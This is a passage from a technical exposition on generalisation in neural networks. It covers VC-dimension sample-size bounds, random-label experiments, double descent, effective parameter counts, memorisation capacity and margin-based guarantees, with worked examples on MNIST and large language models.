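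$$m \ge \frac{32W}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{32U}{\epsilon}$$

examples, then its test error is at most $\epsilon$, except with a probability of $8e^{-1.5W}$. Training doesn't have to fit every example here, yet the requirement still grows only as $1/\epsilon$ (times a logarithm). That is because they ask for a test error of at most twice the training error instead of a fixed gap between the two.

With threshold units instead of ReLUs, the running example needs 261 million examples at 10% error. For the same network, any method that uses fewer than about 24,500 examples will fail on some distribution at least 1% of the time.

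Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too high and suspected that the true constants were close to 1. They also doubted that the logarithm mattered for the distributions and networks people use. Without both, what remains is

$$m \approx \frac{W}{\epsilon},$$

or ten examples per weight for 10% error. Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of adaptive circuits, had already suggested this as a rule of thumb, and they wrote that it seemed to work fairly well in practice. The rule isn't a theorem, though. The theorem has a factor of 332 in front for this network, and the rule is a guess about what a perfect proof would give for typical data.

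### The running example at 10% error

| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Necessary for some distribution | 73,600 |
| Rule of thumb, $W/\epsilon$ | 786,000 |
| Finite class, 16-bit weights | 8.7 million |
| Growth function, without computing $V$ | 52 million |
| Blumer and colleagues' formula, $V = 94{,}080$ | 53 million |
| Blumer and colleagues' formula, $V = 2.09$ million | 1.2 billion |

The finite-class figure comes from counting $2^{16W}$ possible settings of the weights, so $\ln|C|$ is about 872,000. The last row uses the closed formula for ReLU networks, which gave 2.09 million. The row above it uses 94,080, the smallest value $V$ could have. Even if someone proved that $V$ is that small, the formula would still require almost 900 times as many images as MNIST has.

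In the fourth row, we put the layer-by-layer bound on the growth function straight into $2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\epsilon m/2}$ instead of computing $V$ and then applying Sauer's lemma. This needs no new theory and lowers the required sample size from 1.2 billion to 52 million. The layered bound is a polynomial in $m$ of degree 157,101, whereas Sauer's lemma uses only the fact that $V$ is at most 2.09 million and so allows a polynomial of that degree. When a bound on the growth function is available, it is therefore better to calculate the sample size from it directly than to go through the VC dimension.

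None of these results gives a useful guarantee with 60,000 images. For $m = 60{,}000$, the finite-class formula guarantees only that the test error is at most 1,453%. A bound above 100% permits any outcome and is called *vacuous*. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the class could contain no more than about $2^{8{,}650}$ classifiers. That allows 540 weights of 16 bits, fewer than the 785 in a single hidden unit.

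### A language model

Language models have far more parameters, but also far more data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. The 32B model has 34.8 billion parameters in 64 layers and was pre-trained on 21.9 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Its released weights take up 70 gigabytes, or about 16 bits per parameter.

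If every token counts as an example, there are 630 examples per parameter, 63 times what the rule of thumb requires for 10% error. But all the theorems in this section assume independent examples, and neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a whole document as one example and uses the model's average loss over the document as its score. Counting each training sequence as one example is only a rough substitute, because a long document may be cut into several sequences.

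| | Each token an example | Each sequence an example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 21.9 trillion | 2.68 billion |
| Examples per parameter | 630 | 0.08 |
| Compared with the rule of thumb (348 billion) | 63 times too many | 130 times too few |
| Largest possible gap, finite class, 16-bit weights | 9 percentage points | 849 percentage points |

The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality because no language model predicts every token correctly. The guarantee is either fairly good or vacuous, depending on what we count as an example.

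The VC bound is worse under either count. For a yes/no question about the text, the expression $WL\log_2(TW)$ for hard-attention transformers is about 107 trillion, ignoring its constant factor. With that value, Blumer and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of $6 \times 10^{16}$ examples, about 2,700 times the number of tokens. The proven bounds for softmax attention, which the model uses, are much larger.

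*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) proves a bound that uses tokens as data points without assuming they are independent. The bound guarantees performance only when the next tokens are drawn afresh after contexts that occurred in training. It does not cover new contexts, where most users would want a guarantee.

The 32B model is also unusual in having so much data for its size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, or 21 per parameter, and according to *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), recent open models typically get 20 to 25 or more. Even counted by tokens, these ratios are only about twice what the rule of thumb requires at 10% error.

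### The argument for fewer parameters

The formulas seem to support the much older advice to avoid overfitting by using a smaller network.

1. For a fixed number of examples, a network with a larger VC dimension has a larger gap between training and test error.
2. Removing parameters from a network lowers its VC dimension.
3. So removing parameters narrows the gap.
4. So if two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with fewer parameters will have the lower test error.

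In classical linear regression, adding parameters does increase overfitting. Suppose that each label is a weighted sum of $W$ features plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that we estimate the $W$ coefficients from $m$ examples by least squares. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - W/m)$ on the training labels and $\sigma^2(1 + W/m)$ on fresh labels for the same inputs. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 examples, these errors are $0.9\sigma^2$ and $1.1\sigma^2$. Each extra coefficient widens the gap by $2\sigma^2/m$ because it lets the fit follow more of the noise, which raises the variance of its predictions. These are exact values rather than upper bounds, so the parameter count determines the expected gap for a given $m$ and $\sigma^2$.

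Hirotugu Akaike extended the idea to other statistical models in the 1970s. His information criterion, AIC, gives a model with $W$ parameters the score $2W - 2\ln \hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises $\ln \hat L$ by more than 1. The derivation assumes that there are many examples per parameter and that the data can determine each parameter's value. Neural networks violate the second condition even when they satisfy the first. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a hidden unit of a ReLU network and halving the weights coming out of it does not change the network's output.

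Baum and Haussler compared the VC dimension of a network to the "degrees of freedom" in a regression, and people building networks at the time thought the same way. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. Many of its 64,660 connections shared weights, so it had only 9,760 independent parameters. *Optimal Brain Damage*, published the next year by LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, removed weights after training. The method used second derivatives to estimate how much the training error would rise if each weight were set to zero, deleted the weights that mattered least, and trained the rest further.

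Baum and Haussler also have a theorem for pruning. If a method can choose which connections to keep, the relevant class contains every network it might have kept, so the formula gives a larger sample size than it would for a fixed network of the same size. Pruning the threshold version of the running example to a tenth of its connections leaves 7,951 parameters and reduces the sample size from 261 million to 55 million. The reduction is a factor of 4.7 instead of 10 because the logarithm now includes the number of connections in the original network.

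### Does removing parameters lower the VC dimension?

Removing a parameter from a network by fixing a weight at zero can't raise its VC dimension. The original network can compute every classifier the smaller one can, so it shatters every set of points that the smaller one shatters.

But people also use parameter counts to compare networks with different architectures, and there step 2 fails. The sine classifier has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. More ordinary networks can also have a larger VC dimension with fewer parameters. The running example has 78,601 parameters and a VC dimension of at most 1.68 million. Koiran and Sontag's bit-extracting networks, built from threshold and linear units, have $19n - 13$ weights and shatter $n^2$ inputs. With $n = 1{,}400$, such a network has 26,587 weights, about a third as many as the running example, and shatters 1.96 million inputs, so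 its VC dimension is provably larger. The deep threshold network with one input has 91,201 parameters, more than the running example, but its VC dimension is 101.

The mistake is easy to make because the upper bounds increase with $W$. We can't tell how two quantities compare from their upper bounds alone, especially when both bounds are vacuous. Using 50 hidden units instead of 100 lowers the finite-class bound for 60,000 images from 1,453% to 726%, but both exceed 100%, so neither rules out any outcome.

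### Does a large VC dimension cause a large gap?

Step 1 assumes the converse of a guarantee. A large $V$ ensures only that there is *some* distribution on which every learning method does badly, and the one used in the proof labels the points of a shattered set by coin tosses. The 94,080 points that the running example shatters look nothing like handwritten digits, and the labels of digits aren't coin tosses, since two images that differ in one pixel nearly always show the same digit.

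Blumer and colleagues give an example in which learning succeeds despite an infinite VC dimension. Each classifier labels a finite union of intervals on the real line 1 and everything else 0. The number of intervals is unlimited, so the class shatters any finite set. The learner picks a classifier that fits the data with as few intervals as possible. If the true rule consists of three intervals, the learner will never use more than three, even if it doesn't know that number in advance. Unions of up to three intervals have VC dimension 6, so about 3,400 examples are enough for 10% error.

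In this example the required sample size depends on how complicated the truth is and which classifier the learner prefers, not on the VC dimension of the whole class. In defence of step 1, we can't know beforehand that the truth is simple. That is a good reason to want a guarantee that holds for all distributions, but it isn't evidence that a network will overfit on the data at hand.

### Which classifier does training find?

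The theorems in this section bound the error of every classifier in the class that fits the data, including those that no training method would produce. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a flexible network has some weight settings that fit the training data but get the test data wrong, and others that get both right. A large VC dimension indicates that settings of the first kind exist. Whether training finds them depends on the starting weights, the training method and the data, none of which appears in $V$.

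Steps 3 and 4 fail here, even for networks that differ only in width. Adding 100 hidden units to the running example adds both good and bad classifiers to the class, and it could make training more or less likely to find a bad one. The theory doesn't imply that the larger network will overfit more, though it probably will for many combinations of data and training method.

The argument does work when the sample is large enough for the guarantee to apply. For example, a single threshold unit with 784 inputs that fits a million independent examples will have less than 10% test error, whatever the distribution or training method, because the formula requires only 441,000 examples. Most people who worry about overfitting have too few examples for the guarantee to apply.

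### The cost of too few parameters

Step 4 also assumes that the smaller network fits the training data as well as the larger one, which is often false. Test error is the sum of the lowest error that any classifier in the class can achieve and the excess error from choosing a classifier using a finite sample. Cutting parameters can reduce the excess error but raise the lowest achievable error, which more data cannot reduce.

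Suppose the four corners of a square are equally likely, with one diagonal pair labelled 1 and the other 0. A single threshold unit gets at least one corner wrong, because no half-plane separates the two diagonals. Its test error is therefore at least 25% even with unlimited examples. Its generalisation gap is then close to zero, so it doesn't overfit by the definition used here. A network with two hidden threshold units can classify all four corners correctly, but it has 9 parameters instead of 3.

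Having fewer parameters also hurts performance at a larger scale. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-first language models, with between 166 million and 5.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. The smallest has 791 tokens per parameter and the largest has 22. The loss on held-back text, measured in bits per byte, falls with every increase in size, from 0.887 for the smallest model to 0.588 for the largest. If the number of examples per parameter determined performance on new text, the smallest model should have done best.

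## What experiments show about parameter count and overfitting

On standard image datasets, when two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with more parameters often has the lower test error. The argument for fewer parameters implies the opposite.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The random labels carried no information about the images, so any classifier would be wrong on about 90% of new images labeled the same way. They trained four networks on the random labels and on the true labels, using the same settings for both. The figures below are for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images.

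| Network | Parameters | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 90.2% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0.2% | 90.1% | 0% | 23.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | 1,735,178 | 0% | 89.5% | 0% | 47.6% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | 1,209,866 | 0.7% | 89.4% | 0% | 49.5% |

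All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. They also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

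In the columns for true labels, all four networks have zero training error, and the one with the fewest parameters has the highest test error, contrary to the prediction about parameter counts. The small Inception network has 5% fewer parameters than the network with three hidden layers, but its test error is 33 percentage points lower. A difference that large must come from the architecture, since the parameter counts are nearly the same.

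### What the random labels imply about the VC dimension

Fitting one labelling is not shattering, but a labelling drawn at random is unlikely to be an exceptional one. Suppose that a class could fit fewer than one in a million of the yes/no labellings of 50,000 images. Then the chance of drawing one that it can fit would be below one in a million, so a single success is strong evidence that the class can fit at least that share. By Sauer's lemma, its VC dimension $V$ must then be at least 24,400, because the sum of binomial coefficients up to $V$ has to reach a millionth of $2^{50{,}000}$. If the class can fit half the labellings, $V$ is at least 25,000. (Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they report that the same observations hold for yes/no problems.)

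For 10% test error from 50,000 examples, Blumer and colleagues' formula needs $V$ to be at most 89. Using the growth function $\Pi$ directly, through the bound $2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\epsilon m/2}$ on the chance of failure, doesn't help either. If the class can fit half the labellings of the $m$ training images, $\Pi(2m)$ is at least $2^{m-1}$, and the bound is at least

$$2 \cdot 2^{m-1} \cdot 2^{-\epsilon m/2} = 2^{m(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

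Even for $\epsilon = 1$, which allows a test error of 100%, this bound on a probability is $2^{25{,}000}$ for 50,000 images. It is worthless because a probability is never greater than 1.

A better proof would not change this, as long as the guarantee depends only on the class, the number of examples and the training error. All three were the same for the small Inception network in both experiments, but its test error was 14% with the true labels and 90% with random labels. A theorem that holds for every distribution must also hold when the labels are random, so its bound has to allow for the 90%. Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well the best classifier in a class matches random labels on the given inputs, has the same problem because it is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Zhao notes that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit every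 training label.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results rule out the possibility that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class with a low VC dimension. If it did, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too. Since the test error on them is 90%, the training error would also have to be high, but it was nearly zero. Any simplicity the trained networks have must therefore depend on the data.

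Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. All $n$ hidden units share the same $d$ input weights, which send the inputs to $n$ distinct points on a line. Each unit has its own bias, which places its breakpoint just to the left of one of the points. Each unit therefore changes the output only at its own point and those further right, so one can choose the $n$ output weights from left to right to give each point its label in turn. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this takes 120,784 weights.

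### Widening a network that already fits

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports experiments on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The networks had different widths and were trained without explicit regularisation on 50,000 MNIST digits, each shrunk to 100 pixels. Training error reached zero at 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. One would have expected the extra parameters to increase test error, since they could not improve the fit to the training data.

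Wider networks might have lower test error because they can approximate the true rule more closely. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units and changed every label in the dataset to match its output, so that four units were enough to represent the true rule exactly. They then trained networks of different widths on 2,000 of these examples and averaged the results over five runs. Test error still fell as the networks grew beyond the size needed to reach zero training error. It also fell when they gave 5% of the examples random labels.

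Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that training must favour simple solutions, since they believed that the vast majority of weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, believes instead that the settings that fit and generalise vastly outnumber, by volume, those that fit but don't generalise, and that this is more so in larger networks. He cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way, which would be hard to explain if most such settings were bad. On either view, the parameter count isn't what limits overfitting. If Neyshabur and colleagues are right, a different training method could lead to overfitting, while on Wilson's view the choice of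 method matters much less.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied models around the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model first fits every training label. They began with a linear model whose features are waves of random frequency, equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed at random values. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of features. As they added features, the test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks describe. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per example, where the model was no better than guessing. Beyond that it fell again and ended up below the lowest point of the first descent, a pattern they called *double descent*.

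They found a similar curve for networks with 784 inputs, one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits. With $H$ hidden units, such a network has $785H + 10(H+1)$ parameters. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or about 50 hidden units. Our running example of 100 hidden units would have 79,510 parameters if it had ten outputs instead of one, about twice as many as at the peak.

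Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. With $m$ examples, $W$ coefficients and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on fresh labels for the *training* inputs was $\sigma^2(1 + W/m)$. For new inputs the answer is different. If the features are independent standard normal variables, fitting the noise adds on average

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{W}{m-W-1} \quad (W < m-1), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{m}{W-m-1} \quad (W > m+1)$$

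to the test error. When there are more coefficients than examples, infinitely many lists of coefficients fit exactly. The second formula is for the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. With 1,000 examples:

| Coefficients $W$ | Error from fitted noise on new inputs | Error from fitted noise on training inputs, fresh labels |
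|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.11\sigma^2$ | $0.10\sigma^2$ |
| 500 | $1.0\sigma^2$ | $0.50\sigma^2$ |
| 900 | $9.1\sigma^2$ | $0.90\sigma^2$ |
| 990 | $110\sigma^2$ | $0.99\sigma^2$ |
| 1,010 | $111\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,100 | $10\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 2,000 | $1.0\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | $0.11\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |

At $W = m$ only one list of coefficients fits, and it has to reproduce all the noise, however large the coefficients must be. With more coefficients, many lists fit, and the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over many coefficients. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points using random ReLU features. Their model with 40 features had coefficients of (scaled) norm 695, while the one with 4,000 features had a norm of only 159 and gave a visibly smoother curve.

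With these random features, the minimum-norm solution misses a share $1 - m/W$ of the signal on average, which the table doesn't show. The second descent in test error therefore doesn't have to end below the first. It did on MNIST because the smooth solutions happened to suit that data. A smaller norm also doesn't reliably mean lower test error when the features change. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method whose solution had norm 220, and got 1.2% test error. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

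### What moves the peak

For a yes/no question, Belkin and colleagues expect a network to need at least as many parameters as examples to interpolate. The running example has 78,601 parameters, so with the 60,000 MNIST images it would be just beyond the peak, and cutting it to 76 hidden units would put it at the peak. But Neyshabur and colleagues reached zero training error on 50,000 digits with 3,520 weights. They counted wrong labels, whereas Belkin and colleagues minimised the squared error, which is zero only when every output is exactly 0 or 1. The threshold therefore cannot be calculated from $W$ and $m$ alone.

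In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of about zero. When they measured it, they allowed an error of up to 0.1, which they admit is a rule of thumb. They hypothesize that increasing this complexity lowers the test error if the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can raise the test error only if the two numbers are close.

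Unlike the VC dimension, effective complexity depends on the labels and the training procedure, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that changing either one moves the peak:

- **Label noise.** They trained ResNet18s, a type of convolutional network, of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. With 15% wrong labels the test error had a clear peak where the networks began to fit everything. More noise is harder to fit, so it moved the peak towards larger networks. Without added noise, the peak flattened into a plateau.
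- **Data augmentation.** Cropped and flipped copies of the images are also harder to fit, and moved the peak in the same direction.
- **Training time.** Longer training lets the same network fit more examples. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during training. A medium-sized network that only just reached zero training error did best if training stopped early.
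- **More data.** On a German-to-English translation task, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the additional data had moved the peak up to their size.

Noise makes the peak larger, but it is less clear how much noise is needed for a peak to appear. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) trained fully connected networks on 4,000 MNIST digits. With correct labels, the test error fell steadily with width, and a peak appeared when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. But Belkin and colleagues saw a peak without adding noise, as did Nakkiran and colleagues for ResNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise matters because it makes the labels hard for the network to represent, and that any other mismatch between the network and the truth has the same effect. They point out that labels corrupted by a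 fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would produce the same curve as random errors.

Regularisation can hide the peak completely. Early stopping removed it in most of the settings that Nakkiran and colleagues tried, though not for ResNets on CIFAR-100. Belkin and colleagues say the pattern went unnoticed partly because practitioners usually stop training when the error on held-back data no longer improves, and partly because the peak is narrow, so someone who tries only a few model sizes may miss it.

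Regularisation doesn't explain why large networks generalise. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, cropping and weight decay together lowered the test error of the small Inception network from 14% to 11%, a much smaller change than the differences between architectures. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where the test error was 22% with three kinds of regularisation and 40% without any. Even without regularisation, the network did far better than random guessing among the 1,000 classes, which is wrong 99.9% of the time.

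### Is the parameter count the wrong axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reply that double descent appears because the horizontal axis mixes two ways of adding parameters. They re-examined the experiments that Belkin and colleagues had done without neural networks. In one of them, a single decision tree grows more leaves until it fits the data and can't grow further. After that, the experiment adds parameters by averaging more trees. The test error peaks exactly where the experiment switches methods.

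Curth and colleagues then varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, on 10,000 MNIST digits. With the number of trees fixed, the error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves, while adding trees at a fixed number of leaves only lowered it. By switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees, they could move the peak in the error or remove it.

Linear regression also has two ways of adding parameters, although it seems to have only one. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is the same as compressing the features into $m$ combinations without looking at the labels, then fitting $m$ coefficients by ordinary least squares. Beyond the threshold, additional features improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at $m$. In this experiment too, they could move the peak and even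 produce several.

They also propose a better count. Each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights $s_1(x), \ldots, s_m(x)$ that depend on the input $x$. Their *effective number of parameters* is

$$p = m \times \text{the average of } \textstyle\sum_i s_i(x)^2 \text{ over the inputs of interest}.$$

If a method averages the labels of the 10 nearest of 1,000 training examples, each of those 10 labels has weight 1/10. The squared weights sum to 1/10, so $p$ is 1,000 × 1/10 = 100. For ordinary regression with fewer coefficients than examples, $p$ on the training inputs equals the number of coefficients.

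For new inputs, multiplying the middle column of the regression table by $1{,}000/\sigma^2$ gives $p$. The models with 100 and 10,000 coefficients each have about 111 effective parameters, while the model with 1,010 has about 111,000. When the test errors in all three of Curth and colleagues' experiments were plotted against $p$, they returned to the classical U-shape. The last column of the table shows why statisticians hadn't noticed double descent in regression. They traditionally measured the error on fresh labels for the training inputs, and every model that fits the training labels exactly has the same error there, however many coefficients it has.

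This preserves the idea that error depends on complexity, but it doesn't support the advice to use fewer parameters, because the effective count can fall as the raw count rises and is known only after fitting the model. The noise in a prediction has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$, so the effective count $p$ directly measures sensitivity to noise, and some of its agreement with the test error follows from its definition. Curth and colleagues left neural networks as an open question.

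For deep networks, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposed another count, based on the curvature $\lambda_i$ of the training loss in each direction in parameter space. The *effective dimensionality* is $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$ for some constant $\alpha$, so a direction counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it sharply and nearly 0 if they do not. With $\alpha = 1$ and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, three parameters count as 1.9. In ResNet18s of varying width, the effective dimensionality rose with the test loss up to its peak and then fell with it. Curth and colleagues object that it can't explain double descent in linear regression, because there it doesn't fall once there are more parameters than examples. No count has yet been shown to work for both deep networks and linear regression.

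The 2020 paper also found that on CIFAR-100 the test loss showed double descent but the test error did not. The loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it can rise while the number of mistakes falls.

### Do only neural networks behave like this?

Wilson argues that none of these effects is special to deep learning, and reproduces them with much simpler models. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of $x$, for example $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. It fits a simple curve to simple data, because the penalty discourages large coefficients on high powers, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. On three regression problems with training sets of various sizes, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did, on average over 100 fits, at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree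 15.

He also repeated the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a method equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many parameters. It fitted all the training labels, and its test error rose steadily as he altered more of them, as it had with neural networks. Double descent goes back at least to 1989, when Manfred Opper and colleagues described it.

These examples show that a method can have far more parameters than training examples, fit noise perfectly and still generalise, as long as it prefers simple solutions when the data allow them. They don't prove that neural networks generalise for the same reason. A ResNet has no hand-chosen penalty on high powers, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks prefer simpler solutions.

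### How many bits a trained network memorises

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of its training data a network stores. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode its training sequences in fewer bits than they contain, the difference is the amount it has memorised.

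The total number of bits memorised rose with the number of sequences until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, an eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, less than a quarter of the 110 million bits that its 16-bit weights take up.

The networks with the largest known VC dimension use bit extraction, so their capacity grows with precision and depth. But when Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Depth made no clear difference, with an average at 16 bits of 3.5 for one layer and 3.3 for eight. Gradient descent doesn't seem to find bit extraction, at least not on this task.

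*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers of six widths on random data by a similar method and found a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with 3.6 in the earlier study. Its models were tiny, the smallest storing fewer than 5,000 bits. Capacity was again roughly proportional to the parameter count. Both studies measured what training achieved, so their figures are lower limits on what the architectures can store. At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the network in the running example could store 63,000 to 283,000 random yes/no labels. This is only a rough guess, because it applies results for transformers to a different kind of network, but it suggests that the network could memorize 60,000 randomly labelled digits or come close.

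On real text, Morris and colleagues found that test loss rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns.

If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for large models, the K2-Horizon model, with 34.8 billion parameters, can memorise about 125 billion bits. It was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, so its capacity is about 0.006 bits per token, or 47 bits for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. Such a model may store some passages word for word, but it can't memorise most of its training data. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the experiment were more than a thousand times smaller. Still, the ratio of parameters to data is informative about overfitting for this model, because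 the data so greatly exceed its capacity. Image networks with 24 to 35 parameters per example are in the opposite situation.

### When a smaller network helps

In these experiments, removing parameters lowered the test error only for networks close to the interpolation threshold, mostly with noisy labels. In the regression table, cutting the number of coefficients from 990 to 500 reduces the error from noise by a factor of 110. For the random-feature model on MNIST, cutting 10,000 features to a few thousand or fewer turned a useless classifier into a good one. Removing parameters raised the test error for networks well past the threshold. A smaller network usually also has a higher test error well below the threshold, although its generalisation gap is usually smaller because it fits the training data less closely.

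One can find out which case applies by training the network to completion and checking the training error. If the error only just reaches zero, or stays above it, a few narrower and wider versions are worth trying.

| What training shows | Likely effect of a smaller network |
|---|---|
| The training error stays high, and well above the share of wrong labels | Smaller gap, higher test error |
| The training error is below the share of wrong labels, and the network only just fits or nearly fits | Could go either way, and may help a lot |
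| Much narrower networks also reach zero training error | Higher test error |

A classifier that follows the true rule disagrees with every wrong label, so its training error equals the share of wrong labels. A network with a lower training error must be fitting some of the noise. Near the threshold, alternatives to removing parameters include stopping early, adding regularisation, and averaging the outputs of several networks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging helps significantly there. A much wider network may do better still.

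A network's ability to fit random labels does not help with this decision, because networks with 14% and 49% test error fit them equally well in the table from Zhang and colleagues. All the width experiments trained each network from scratch. Removing weights from a trained network, as in Optimal Brain Damage, starts from a solution reached by training the larger network, so the curves from the width experiments may not apply to the smaller network that results.

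The final choice of network size should rest on held-back data, using the measure that matters for the application, and the sizes tried should range from much smaller to much larger than the threshold. If we train ten networks of different sizes and measure their errors on 10,000 held-back examples, then with 99% probability all ten measurements are within two percentage points of the true test errors. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality applied to all ten networks, and it holds regardless of how many parameters they have.

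## Guarantees from weight size and description length instead of parameter count

The random-label experiments showed that the same network can fit the training set equally well whether or not it generalises. A useful guarantee for a network with more parameters than examples must therefore depend on the weights found by training, not only on the architecture. Most such guarantees use either the size of the weights or the number of bits needed to describe the network.

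### Small weights and wide margins

The VC dimension does not depend on how far outputs lie from the threshold, but training usually minimises a smooth loss that pushes them away from it. The *margin* of an example is its output multiplied by its label, which is −1 or 1. With the threshold at zero, the margin is negative for a mistake and otherwise equals the output's distance from the threshold. If the average squared error on the training set is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a margin of ½ or less, because each of those has a squared error of at least ¼.

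Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a guarantee that uses margins. A class of real-valued functions *$\gamma$-shatters* a set of inputs if each input has a cut-off such that, for every labelling, some function in the class lies at least $\gamma$ above the cut-offs of the inputs labelled 1 and at least $\gamma$ below the others. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest such set. If $d$ is this dimension at scale $\gamma/16$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class has a test error below

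$$\text{(fraction of training examples with margin below } \gamma) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{50em}{d}\,\log_2(1250m)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, $n$ inputs and output weights whose magnitudes sum to at most $A$, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order $A^2n/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of hidden units.

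A lemma of Bernard Maurey explains why. If we pick $k$ hidden units at random, with probability proportional to the magnitude of their output weights, and average their outputs, each multiplied by $A$ and the sign of its output weight, the expected value of the average is the original network's output. If the units' outputs lie between −1 and 1 and $A = 10$, the typical error is at most $10/\sqrt{k}$, so 1,600 picks typically come within about 0.25 of the original output, whether the network has ten thousand hidden units or ten million. At a resolution of $\gamma$, a wide network with small weights is therefore no more flexible than a much narrower one.

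The theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds from VC theory, which apply to guarantees that use the training sample only to count mistakes. Bartlett's bound also counts the examples that the network classifies correctly by a small margin. On a shattered set labelled by coin tosses, a network with small weights can classify every training example correctly, but many of the margins must then be small, which makes the first term of the bound large.

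Limiting the weights doesn't lower the VC dimension, since multiplying all the output weights by a tiny positive number leaves every label unchanged. With limited weights and unlimited hidden units, the VC dimension is infinite but the fat-shattering dimension is finite. Fitting a labelling can take large weights. The running example shatters 78,400 black-and-white images with outputs of ½ or 0, so its best possible margin is ¼. For random labels, the magnitudes of the weights into each hidden unit add up to about 784, and the output weights add up to 100.

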